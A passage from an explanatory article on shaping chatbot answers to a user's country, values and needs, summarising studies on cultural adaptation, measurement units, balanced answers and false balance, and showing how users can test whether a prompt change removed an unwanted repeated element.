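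Measured by total distance across all six countries, seven of the eight models came closer to the real results, while Llama 3.1 ended up 27% further away. The match improved by 22% for India, 19% for Japan and 17% for China, though the models remained far from the real answers for Japan and China. For France, it worsened by 14%, and every model told to reflect France gave answers closer to those of Americans.

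A correction can also go too far. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers the most from country to country, but weren't among the three most accurate models. Luther and Brown think the two models overshot. If so, a user could get a caricature of a country instead of an American default. In a companion study of six models, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), naming China in an English prompt improved the match with Chinese survey results by 30%. Naming the United States made the match with American results 4% worse, probably because most of the models were already close to those results.

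Units of measurement make a clearer test than values because each country has standard units. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026), Miao, Zhu and Shwartz gave models conversations containing hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop. They then showed the models a picture and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

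After one hint, the best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. The models were much less reliable at using that country's units. The gap narrowed for most of them when the user stated the country outright, and it mostly closed for the larger models when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. Without any hints, Gemini gave every price in dollars, although it mostly used metric units for everything else.

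When users mention their country, it helps to say how it should affect the answer. "We live in Leeds, so give prices in pounds and include council pools" is clearer than "We live in Leeds", which leaves the model to work out what should change. A user who isn't sure what should change can first ask which parts of the answer depend on where they live, then ask for a revised version.

Being specific also leaves less room for stereotypes, which Miao and colleagues identify as one risk of adapting answers to a user's culture. For example, an answer to someone in India who asks for prices in rupees doesn't need a metaphor about clay pots.

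### Asking for balance or a second source

Requests for balance can work well on questions of values. In the Stanford study, prompting models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested an easily copied format: one short paragraph for each side, then a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. On average, approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% between opposing sides. Approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that argued the participant's own side.

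Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, requesting the same format to remove one slant can introduce another by creating false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) classes it as a bias towards the fringe view.

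*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of three models shifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and a Llama model stated the scientific consensus more often. That finding may not apply when users ask for both sides. It is safer to ask what the evidence shows, then separately ask for the main views on what to do about the issue.

Even a balanced answer contains only the arguments the model supplies, so checking an encyclopedia or a book is a better way to find what it omits. A second chatbot is less dependable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on open-ended questions and scored sets of 50 answers for quality and variety. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised the score from 23.8% to 25.6% on one collection of questions but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another.

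### Checking that the remedy worked

Any of these changes to a request can fail on a particular model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that none of the prompt-based remedies it tested worked consistently across models to stop biases from carrying over. To check a change, one can run a paired test of the old and new requests, count how often the original addition appears with each, and then look for anything that has replaced it.

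Suppose that 20 stories have one heroine each. At first, eight are called Elara, five are called Mara and seven have unique names, so the SR is (8 × 7 + 5 × 4) / (20 × 19) = 76/380, or 20%. After the user bans Elara and Mara, six heroines are called Rowan and the rest have unique names, so the SR falls to 30/380, or about 8%. Counting only the banned names would miss Rowan and make the ban look completely successful. Twenty stories are enough to notice a new favourite like Rowan, but far too few to distinguish an SR of 0.4% from one of 0.8%.

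The user should also check that the answer still has its useful parts. An instruction like "Skip the warnings" may remove the advice never to practise alone along with the advice to see a doctor.

### Which additions to leave

An addition should stay if leaving it out could endanger or mislead someone. Any other addition should be changed if it keeps recurring and could sway a decision, or if it makes the answer less useful. The rest can stay unless they are annoying enough to justify the effort of changing them.

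By this rule, the two safety rules in the swimming answer should stay. The advice to see a doctor is a closer call, but it is worth one extra sentence for a 70-year-old whose health the chatbot knows nothing about. The mention of the AI app should go if it keeps appearing, and so should the warning about fear, which might discourage someone who isn't afraid. The dollar prices should be in pounds if the family lives in Leeds. The opening compliment can stay, since readers can skip it in about a second.
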